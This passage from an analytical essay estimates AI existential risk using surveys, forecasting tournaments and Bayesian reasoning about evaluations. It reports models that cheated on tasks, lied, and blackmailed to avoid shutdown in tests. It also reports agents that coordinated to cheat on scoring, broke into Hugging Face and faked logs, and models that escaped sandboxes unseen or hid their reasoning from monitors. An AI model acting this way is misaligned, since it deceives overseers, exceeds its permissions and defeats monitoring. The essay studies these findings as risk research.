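Some of the assumptions may overstate the guards' chances. Nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from the best trusted supervisor, and 400 could be far too few. In an evenly balanced game, a single guard facing a gap of 800 points has a 1% chance of winning. The hidden faults were also simpler than real attacks on software, and a person could often spot them.

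The word "constant" is also misleading, because the success of oversight depends on how people design it, whereas nitrogen would have behaved the same way at high temperatures whoever built the bomb. Engels and colleagues recommend methods that give the guard an advantage from the start and in which extra ability helps the guard more than its opponent. Two companies with equally capable AIs could therefore face different odds.

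Someone who expects disaster could object that the 50% chance of recovery is too high. An AI that can defeat its overseers can probably also stop people from regaining control, so the two failures share a cause. This is a good reason to raise the chance of no recovery from 50% to, say, 90%. The total then becomes 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 24%. To get the total above 90%, she would also have to be nearly certain that a superintelligence would try to escape, and games in which the experimenters told the AI to try can't show that.

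## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Several research groups have collected estimates from hundreds or thousands of people rather than relying on one person's step-by-step estimate, hoping that individual errors would partly cancel out. The typical estimate ranges from well under 1% to about 50%, depending on who answered, which event they were estimating, and how the researchers averaged the results.

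### Asking AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. In October 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0 to 70%.

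The question set no deadline and didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence. Other respondents saw slightly different versions. A group of 655 was asked about the next 100 years, and their median was still 5%, but their mean was lower, at 14.4%. Another 661 estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. These estimates should be no higher than those for the general question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same anomaly, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people find an outcome easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

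Nearly everyone also answered a question that assumed machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for the worst result was 9%. That category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes very capable AI, so the mean should if anything have been above 16.2%. Respondents probably gave the worst result less because they had to divide 100% among five options.

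Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Respondents could answer 0%, and some did, but the examples in a question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when the researchers first showed the graduates the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may be harder to sway, but the survey didn't test this.

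Only 15% of the people invited took part. The invitations described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and checks found no large bias. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This may be because thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

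*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in an earlier survey, from 2019, the median probability that 296 researchers gave to an extremely bad result was 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, the medians for extinction or disempowerment didn't change, but the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Either respondents think the danger has little to do with when such machines arrive, or they didn't connect the two answers.

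### Median, mean and geometric mean

The survey's headline figure could be the median answer, 5%, or the mean, 16.2%. Very high answers from a minority raise the mean, but the median is the middle answer, so it stays the same however extreme the others become.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of people, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose five people answer 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. The product of these odds is 3.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and its fifth root is 0.0315. This converts to a pooled probability of 0.0315/1.0315, or 3.1%.

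| Five invented answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 5% | 19.2% | 3.1% |
| Lowest answer changed to 0.0001% | 5% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| Highest answer changed to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 6.2% |

The mean barely changes if the least worried person says one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The geometric mean is sensitive to both the lowest and highest answers. It is also useful that if all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers gave that answer, so anyone who applies this method to the survey has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result depends on the number they choose.

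Someone who thinks one of the five people is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, because it gives each person's answer a one-in-five weight. The median is safer if some answers might be jokes or typing errors.

### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months discussing their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons, and they could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

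Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives median forecasts for catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for extinction, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000. About 88 superforecasters and 30 AI specialists answered.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
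| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. This estimate doesn't cover futures in which people survive without any power, which partly explains why it is lower than the AI researchers' 5%.

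Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to think the danger was lower. The top-scoring fifth of the AI specialists gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. But that group had five people, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also forecast the distant future more accurately. Superforecasters did better than specialists mainly at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

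Few participants changed their minds in response to the arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

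Participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. Another had wanted calls where people could examine each other's assumptions.

After the tournament, some participants also estimated the chance of extinction assuming that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. For 2100, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. For 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The ratio between the groups therefore fell from about nine to six, and then to just over two. (The follow-up question asked about extinction without naming a cause, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI.)

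### Why the two sides disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to explain the gap. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, write and talk by video for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed even these changes to something other than the discussion.

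The outcome weakens the idea that slow written comments had kept the tournament's participants from agreeing. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, so they were not careless. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups gave a median probability close to 90% that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected change to be slow, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals more often and had less confidence in society's response.

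The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low reported well-being in that time. This range of outcomes is much broader than the one in the main question, so the figures don't show that the sceptics expect extinction eventually. But many sceptics did consider their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

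The main question was also narrow. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it left out an AI takeover in which a large population survived but no longer held power. A person could give 0.12% to the outcomes it covered and a far higher probability to an existential catastrophe as defined earlier.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

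### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026, in which the institute again asked about the risk that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

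Asking for conditional probabilities separates views about the speed of progress from views about danger. Someone who accepts both figures and gives each scenario a 50% chance should put the overall risk at 6%. If recent progress convinces her that the fast scenario is 80% likely, the risk rises to 8.4%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either scenario is.

For a much smaller disaster, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the superforecasters' median was 70% and the experts' was 62%. So the superforecasters' scepticism in the tournament was about far larger catastrophes, not about AI harm in general.

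MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a result that looks very different. Researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy (University of Queensland, 2026). Assuming practical precautions, the experts gave odds that high in five areas.

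If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. That is hard to reconcile with the other panel's estimate of a 62% chance by 2050 of a disaster that could kill as few as 50 people. The risks may overlap heavily, which could make the combined chance much lower. The experts may also have judged each area without considering what their answers implied together.

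Both readers and the people who run a panel can also misunderstand what it was estimating. In early material about its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as a plain probability, when it was a forecast of how panel members would answer a question. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the wording after a reader objected.

### Who takes part

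Organisers of a public event about AI at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to selection, since worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

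Selection also affects surveys of people who work on the danger. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't specify AI as the cause. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the range 5 to 95%. People who think the danger is negligible seldom build a career on preventing it, so the organisers probably had few of them to invite.

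This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, for a mean of 4.8%. If the worried researchers are nine times as likely to go into AI safety, the field will contain equal numbers of both groups and its mean will be 16%, more than three times as high, even though no one has changed their mind.

The tournament's specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk were probably more open than most to unusual ideas.

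The selected group may still be right. Cardiologists worry more about heart disease than other people do, partly because they know more about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The people who know the arguments best tend to be those who already found them convincing, and surveys of either group can't separate the effects of knowledge and selection.

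### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI researchers' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers had been five times as large. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, ahead of misuse, competition and accidents within organisations.

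Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements. They may agree closely because the models learned from much the same text. That text probably included published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' alignment training may also have pushed the answers closer together.

Two of the patterns are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of their plausible range. Kauk says the better models' answers may partly reflect knowledge of their own abilities, though his results don't show this. As one test, he suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%.

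### Does short-range skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who are good at such questions can also forecast the distant future.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which gives a little evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average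 probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

This counts somewhat in the specialists' favour, but all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on the short-range questions were about as worried about the long-run risks as those who did badly.

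Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule works well for most short-range questions but is useless for extinction, because it would predict survival every year, regardless of the risk. Pooling the forecasts helped, and their median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. But pooling removes only the errors that differ between people, and nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

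The AI researchers seem to have underestimated AI too. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. Three years later, Alpöge found a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. The comparison is not exact, because the survey's question required the AI to work without further human help. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's monthly panel still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

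People who were wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about how dangerous a given level of AI would be. But if they gave low estimates of the risk partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive late, they should now raise those estimates.

### What agreement and spread are evidence of

Agreement is strong evidence only if people reached the same answer separately. If the errors in n estimates have an average correlation of r with one another, and the estimates are equally reliable, their mean is as precise as that of

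n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 language models are worth about two independent opinions. The true correlation could well be higher. Even a correlation of 0.1 among the 1,321 AI researchers, who read many of the same papers and news stories, would reduce them to about ten. Surveying another thousand would add almost nothing.

If everyone has roughly the same evidence and it supports a single figure, a wide spread shows that individual estimates are unreliable. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was 23 percentage points, so their typical error (the root of the average squared error) must be at least that large, whatever the right figure is. Like the cardiologists' disagreement about the scans, this spread is no reason to think the risk is small.

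It doesn't justify ignoring one side either. In the follow-up study, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%. A reader who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 10%. If she gives the worried group only a one-in-ten chance of being right, she should still put it at 2.1%. To get below 1%, she has to be more than 95% confident in the sceptics, and neither their record on short-range questions nor eight weeks of argument supports that much confidence.

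## How evidence from current models should move the estimate

The sceptics and the worried forecasters argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. New evidence might move them more than argument did, and researchers have tested many more capable models since the study ended in 2023. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change an estimate.

### The likelihood ratio

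The rule is easiest to apply to odds, so a probability of 50% becomes 1 to 1. If E is some new piece of evidence about a model, then

odds of alignment after E = odds before × P(E|aligned) / P(E|misaligned).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the model is aligned than if it is misaligned.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being aligned. She gives it a test that aligned models pass 99% of the time and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, so it raises the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 91%. But if misaligned models usually recognise the test and therefore pass it 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.1, and a pass raises the probability to 52%.

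A test can be worth running even if passing it provides almost no reassurance, because failing it can still be strong evidence of misalignment. If misaligned models fail 90% of the time and aligned ones 1%, a failure cuts the probability of alignment from 50% to about 1%. If misaligned models recognise the test and fail only 10% of the time, a failure still cuts it to about 9%.

The developer probably doesn't know how often misaligned models recognise her test. If she gives each of the two cases a 50% chance, she should expect misaligned models to pass half the time, and a pass moves her estimate to 66%.

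Running more tests helps if the results are independent. Two independent passes with a ratio of 9.9 each would multiply to a ratio of 98 and take her from 50% to 99%. But if 90% of misaligned models would recognise every test of this kind, no number of passes can take her above 53%. (The theorem about two models that behave identically in every test describes the extreme case, in which the ratio is exactly 1.)

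### Ten thousand clean tests

Even when models can't recognise a test, the number of tests limits what clean results can establish. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of situations, and each test uses a situation drawn independently at random. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so after a clean run statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

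Ten thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03%. If people use the model for a billion actions, that limit still allows up to 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion actions would take three billion tests without a failure.

In practice the limit is usually weaker than this. Ten thousand variations on a hundred scenarios may give little more evidence than a hundred independent tests, which would put the limit at 3%. Failures can also go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor catches half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

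The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand safe daytime landings don't establish a limit on how often a pilot crashes at night. Similarly, tests of a model that can only write text don't establish a limit on how often it fails once it can run programs for days.

### Better audit scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from automated audits, which Jan Leike, then head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). An auditing AI receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will soon be shut down unless people are harmed. It tries to get the model being tested to misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript.

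Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues because several models from 2024 and early 2025 had behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Within months the memo looked out of date. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike says fairly simple extra training cut agentic misalignment, the fault behind the blackmail, to essentially zero.

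Leike concludes that newer models' ability to recognise audits has some effect on their scores, but a minor one compared with the progress he describes. Anthropic's researchers looked for evaluation awareness in the models' internals. While working on Opus 4.5, they found and removed a set of training data that caused a lot of it. The finished model was much less aware of being tested, and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been inflating the scores, reducing it should have made them worse.

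This is a good argument, but not a controlled experiment, since other parts of the training may have changed too. The researchers also could measure only the awareness their methods detect. Leike doesn't extend his conclusion to other companies' models.

The audits don't rule out that alignment is a hard problem. Leike writes that researchers are working "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) argues that most of the trust in current models comes from what they can't do. They could not seize power even if they tried, so the fact that none has done so is almost no evidence about whether they would want to.

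Olah's levels of difficulty give a rough idea of how far the audits should move the estimate. In the earlier example, the steam-engine, Apollo and P versus NP levels had probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and the overall chance of success was 59%. Suppose audit results this good had a 90% chance of appearing by now if the problem is at the easiest level, 60% at the middle one and 50% at the hardest. The levels' probabilities then become 51%, 38% and 11%, and the chance of success rises to 66%. The increase is modest because even a very hard problem could be easy at first.

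A model's behaviour can also be changed easily for the worse as well as for the better. Leike notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If the failure rate halves while the harm from a typical failure triples, the expected harm grows by 50%.

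### How far alignment training spreads

An audit score is more informative if the training that produced it looked nothing like the audit. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

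Training on cases like those in the test improved a model's score on that test but not on separate audits. A model trained on one kind of question will probably do well on such questions whether or not it has learned anything general, so the likelihood ratio for a good score is close to 1. A good score after very different training is harder to explain without general learning.

The company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sees the overall record as less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

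The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training spreads widely, although one of their own methods didn't. To estimate the odds, we need to know whether developers can predict which training will spread to situations they can't test. Occasional successes found by trying several methods and checking the results are only weak evidence that they can, because developers might be unable to check a superintelligence this way.

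### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July.

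According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. At least one agent refused to take part after judging another agent's activity malicious, according to a version of the report posted on LessWrong.

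Nobody told these agents to attack an outside company, whereas in some experiments researchers tell a model to escape or to defeat a guard. The incident is therefore evidence about whether AIs would try to get around human control, as well as whether they could. AISI had a smaller case in a cybersecurity test that its staff had set up wrongly and that had no solution. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it targeted AISI's evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert, though it did no damage and no information leaked. Because the two cases occurred at different organisations, a quirk in one company's set-up is a less likely explanation.

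Neither case shows a model seeking power for its own sake. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a better score, and a developer might be able to train that fault away, as Anthropic did with blackmail. But such training could teach models to avoid getting caught rather than to respect the restriction, and later audits would look good either way.

The number of agents can also mislead. Seven hundred agents that read the same messages and come from the same developer are much closer to one observation than to seven hundred. A single incident is also weak evidence when people use AI on a huge scale. Suppose they run 100 million agent tasks in a year. If one task in ten million leads to a break-in, they should expect ten break-ins, and if one in a hundred thousand does, they should expect a thousand. At least one break-in is almost certain at either rate, so hearing about one doesn't help to tell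 which rate is right. The total would help, but nobody has a reliable count. The July attack was more informative than an ordinary failure because hundreds of agents cooperated for days and interfered with the records of what they had done.

That interference affects other evidence too. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were fake, and researchers who judge a model's behaviour from transcripts usually assume they are genuine. One LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators, and called for the kind of access that official crash investigators get. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

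### When a quiet monitor means less

Developers also watch models while people are using them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which is a valuable source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

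By December 2026, several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

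In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

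Because the researchers told the models to do these things, the results are weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape unprompted. They matter mainly because they change how strongly other evidence should count. Suppose a monitor misses 15% of a misaligned model's attempts and never raises a false alarm. If a misaligned model would certainly make one attempt during a trial, a trial with no alarms raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 87%. If the monitor misses 45%, the same result raises it only to 69%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of alignment for the newer model, even if it is no more likely to misbehave than the old one.

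Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. This is a problem because much of the evidence that they are getting safer comes from watching them. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

### Hubinger's three threats

When someone gives a probability before and after seeing evidence, dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio implied by the change. Hubinger's figures are useful for this because he gives separate estimates for different dangers. He described three ways training could go catastrophically wrong at the beginning of 2024, and revisited them nearly two years later in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

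The first danger was that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, would by itself produce a misaligned AI. He lowered his estimate of this from 5 to 10% down to 1 to 5%, because developers had scaled up pre-training a great deal and still got systems that predict text, not agents with goals of their own. Using the midpoints, 7.5% and 3%, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.6.

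Reducing the odds that pre-training is catastrophic by a factor of 2.6 seems reasonable. If pre-training is harmless, people would expect to have seen no trouble so far. If it is going to be catastrophic at some scale, a factor of 2.6 corresponds to a 38% chance that no trouble would have appeared yet. Someone who thinks trouble would appear only in much larger models might make that chance 80% and reduce the odds by a factor of just 1.25. Hubinger had other grounds for optimism, since he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that training a model only to predict would probably be safe.

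The other two dangers come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Hubinger had given a 10 to 15% chance that this stage would catastrophically select misaligned personas, the characters a model plays, and a 20 to 25% chance that enough training on long real-world tasks would create misaligned agents. He did not say he had lowered either figure, even though he considers current models pretty well aligned.

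His reason is that the evidence so far has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for both. The misaligned personas that researchers had caught were easy to detect, because their bad intentions often appeared in their written reasoning and made-up scenarios were enough to bring them out. Finding and fixing these personas doesn't show that researchers could do the same with one that hid well. Developers had also not yet done much of the training on long tasks that he feared, so its results could not have shown up.

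Hubinger doesn't combine his estimates for the three dangers, which may share causes. If the dangers were independent, the midpoints of his original figures would give a 37% chance that at least one was catastrophic. Lowering only the first estimate brings this down to 34%. A reader who treated two years of good news about pre-training as good news about all three dangers, and divided the odds of each by 2.6, would get 17%.

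Hubinger published these figures eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may be evidence for his third danger, because the agents pursued a goal over several days and gathered information and access along the way. Someone who starts at 22.5% and thinks the attack was twice as likely if that danger is real as if it isn't should move to 37%. But cheating for a better score is also a familiar fault in models that have had little training on long tasks, so a factor of two may be too high.

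### Dalrymple's change of mind

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, made a much larger revision. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumed no further progress on alignment. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue by Vals and davidad (Dalrymple's online name), he wrote that he still considered "the 5-8% risk unacceptable".

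If we take the midpoints of his ranges, 45% and 6.5%, his estimated odds of extinction fell by a factor of about 12. The factor is between about 8 and 19 depending on which ends of the ranges we use. To justify the drop between the midpoints, his evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if AI kills everyone.

Around 2012, Dalrymple wasn't worried about AI, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. He changed his mind after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the win showed that strategic ability could develop without anything like wisdom. He now thinks recent language models have learned what it means to be good from human writing, and are close enough to goodness for further self-improvement to bring them closer. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour,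 he says that what he has seen is "vastly more likely" on his old view than on the one he adopted after AlphaGo.

That comparison leaves out a possibility close to Hubinger's main worry. Models might learn what goodness is from human writing and behave well today, but acquire other aims when developers train them heavily on long tasks. If so, we would also expect pleasant models in January 2026. The table uses invented figures to show how much difference this possibility makes. "Looks good" is the chance of seeing models that seem as good as the ones Dalrymple saw.

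| Theory | Before | Looks good | After | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models that learn from people become good | 45% | 80% | 67% | 2% |
| Capability and goodness develop separately | 35% | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| Models learn goodness, but later training gives them other aims | 20% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The observations are twenty times as likely on the first theory as on the second, so they nearly eliminate the second. But they don't change the odds between the first and the third. The total risk falls from 45% to 27%, still far above Dalrymple's 6.5%. To reach 6.5%, he would need to have started with less than a 3% chance on the third theory, even if his observations had ruled out the second completely.

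He argues against the third theory that training in which AIs judge other AIs' answers strengthens good values, and that models trained more by automatic checks on whether an answer is correct have turned out worse. His main examples are Opus 4.5 for the first kind of training and o3 for the second. But these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports his explanation only weakly. The July attack came from agents built by the company whose training he had rated lower, so the attack counts against his view less than one by Claude agents would have.

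Much of his evidence is also hard for others to assess. He lists trends in misalignment scores, but also what he calls "non-transferable" evidence from his own investigations. He considers Anthropic's misalignment score an unreliable measure of the goodness he has in mind, and thinks people with more than a thousand hours' experience of language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, which he blames partly on the hostile instructions companies give them.

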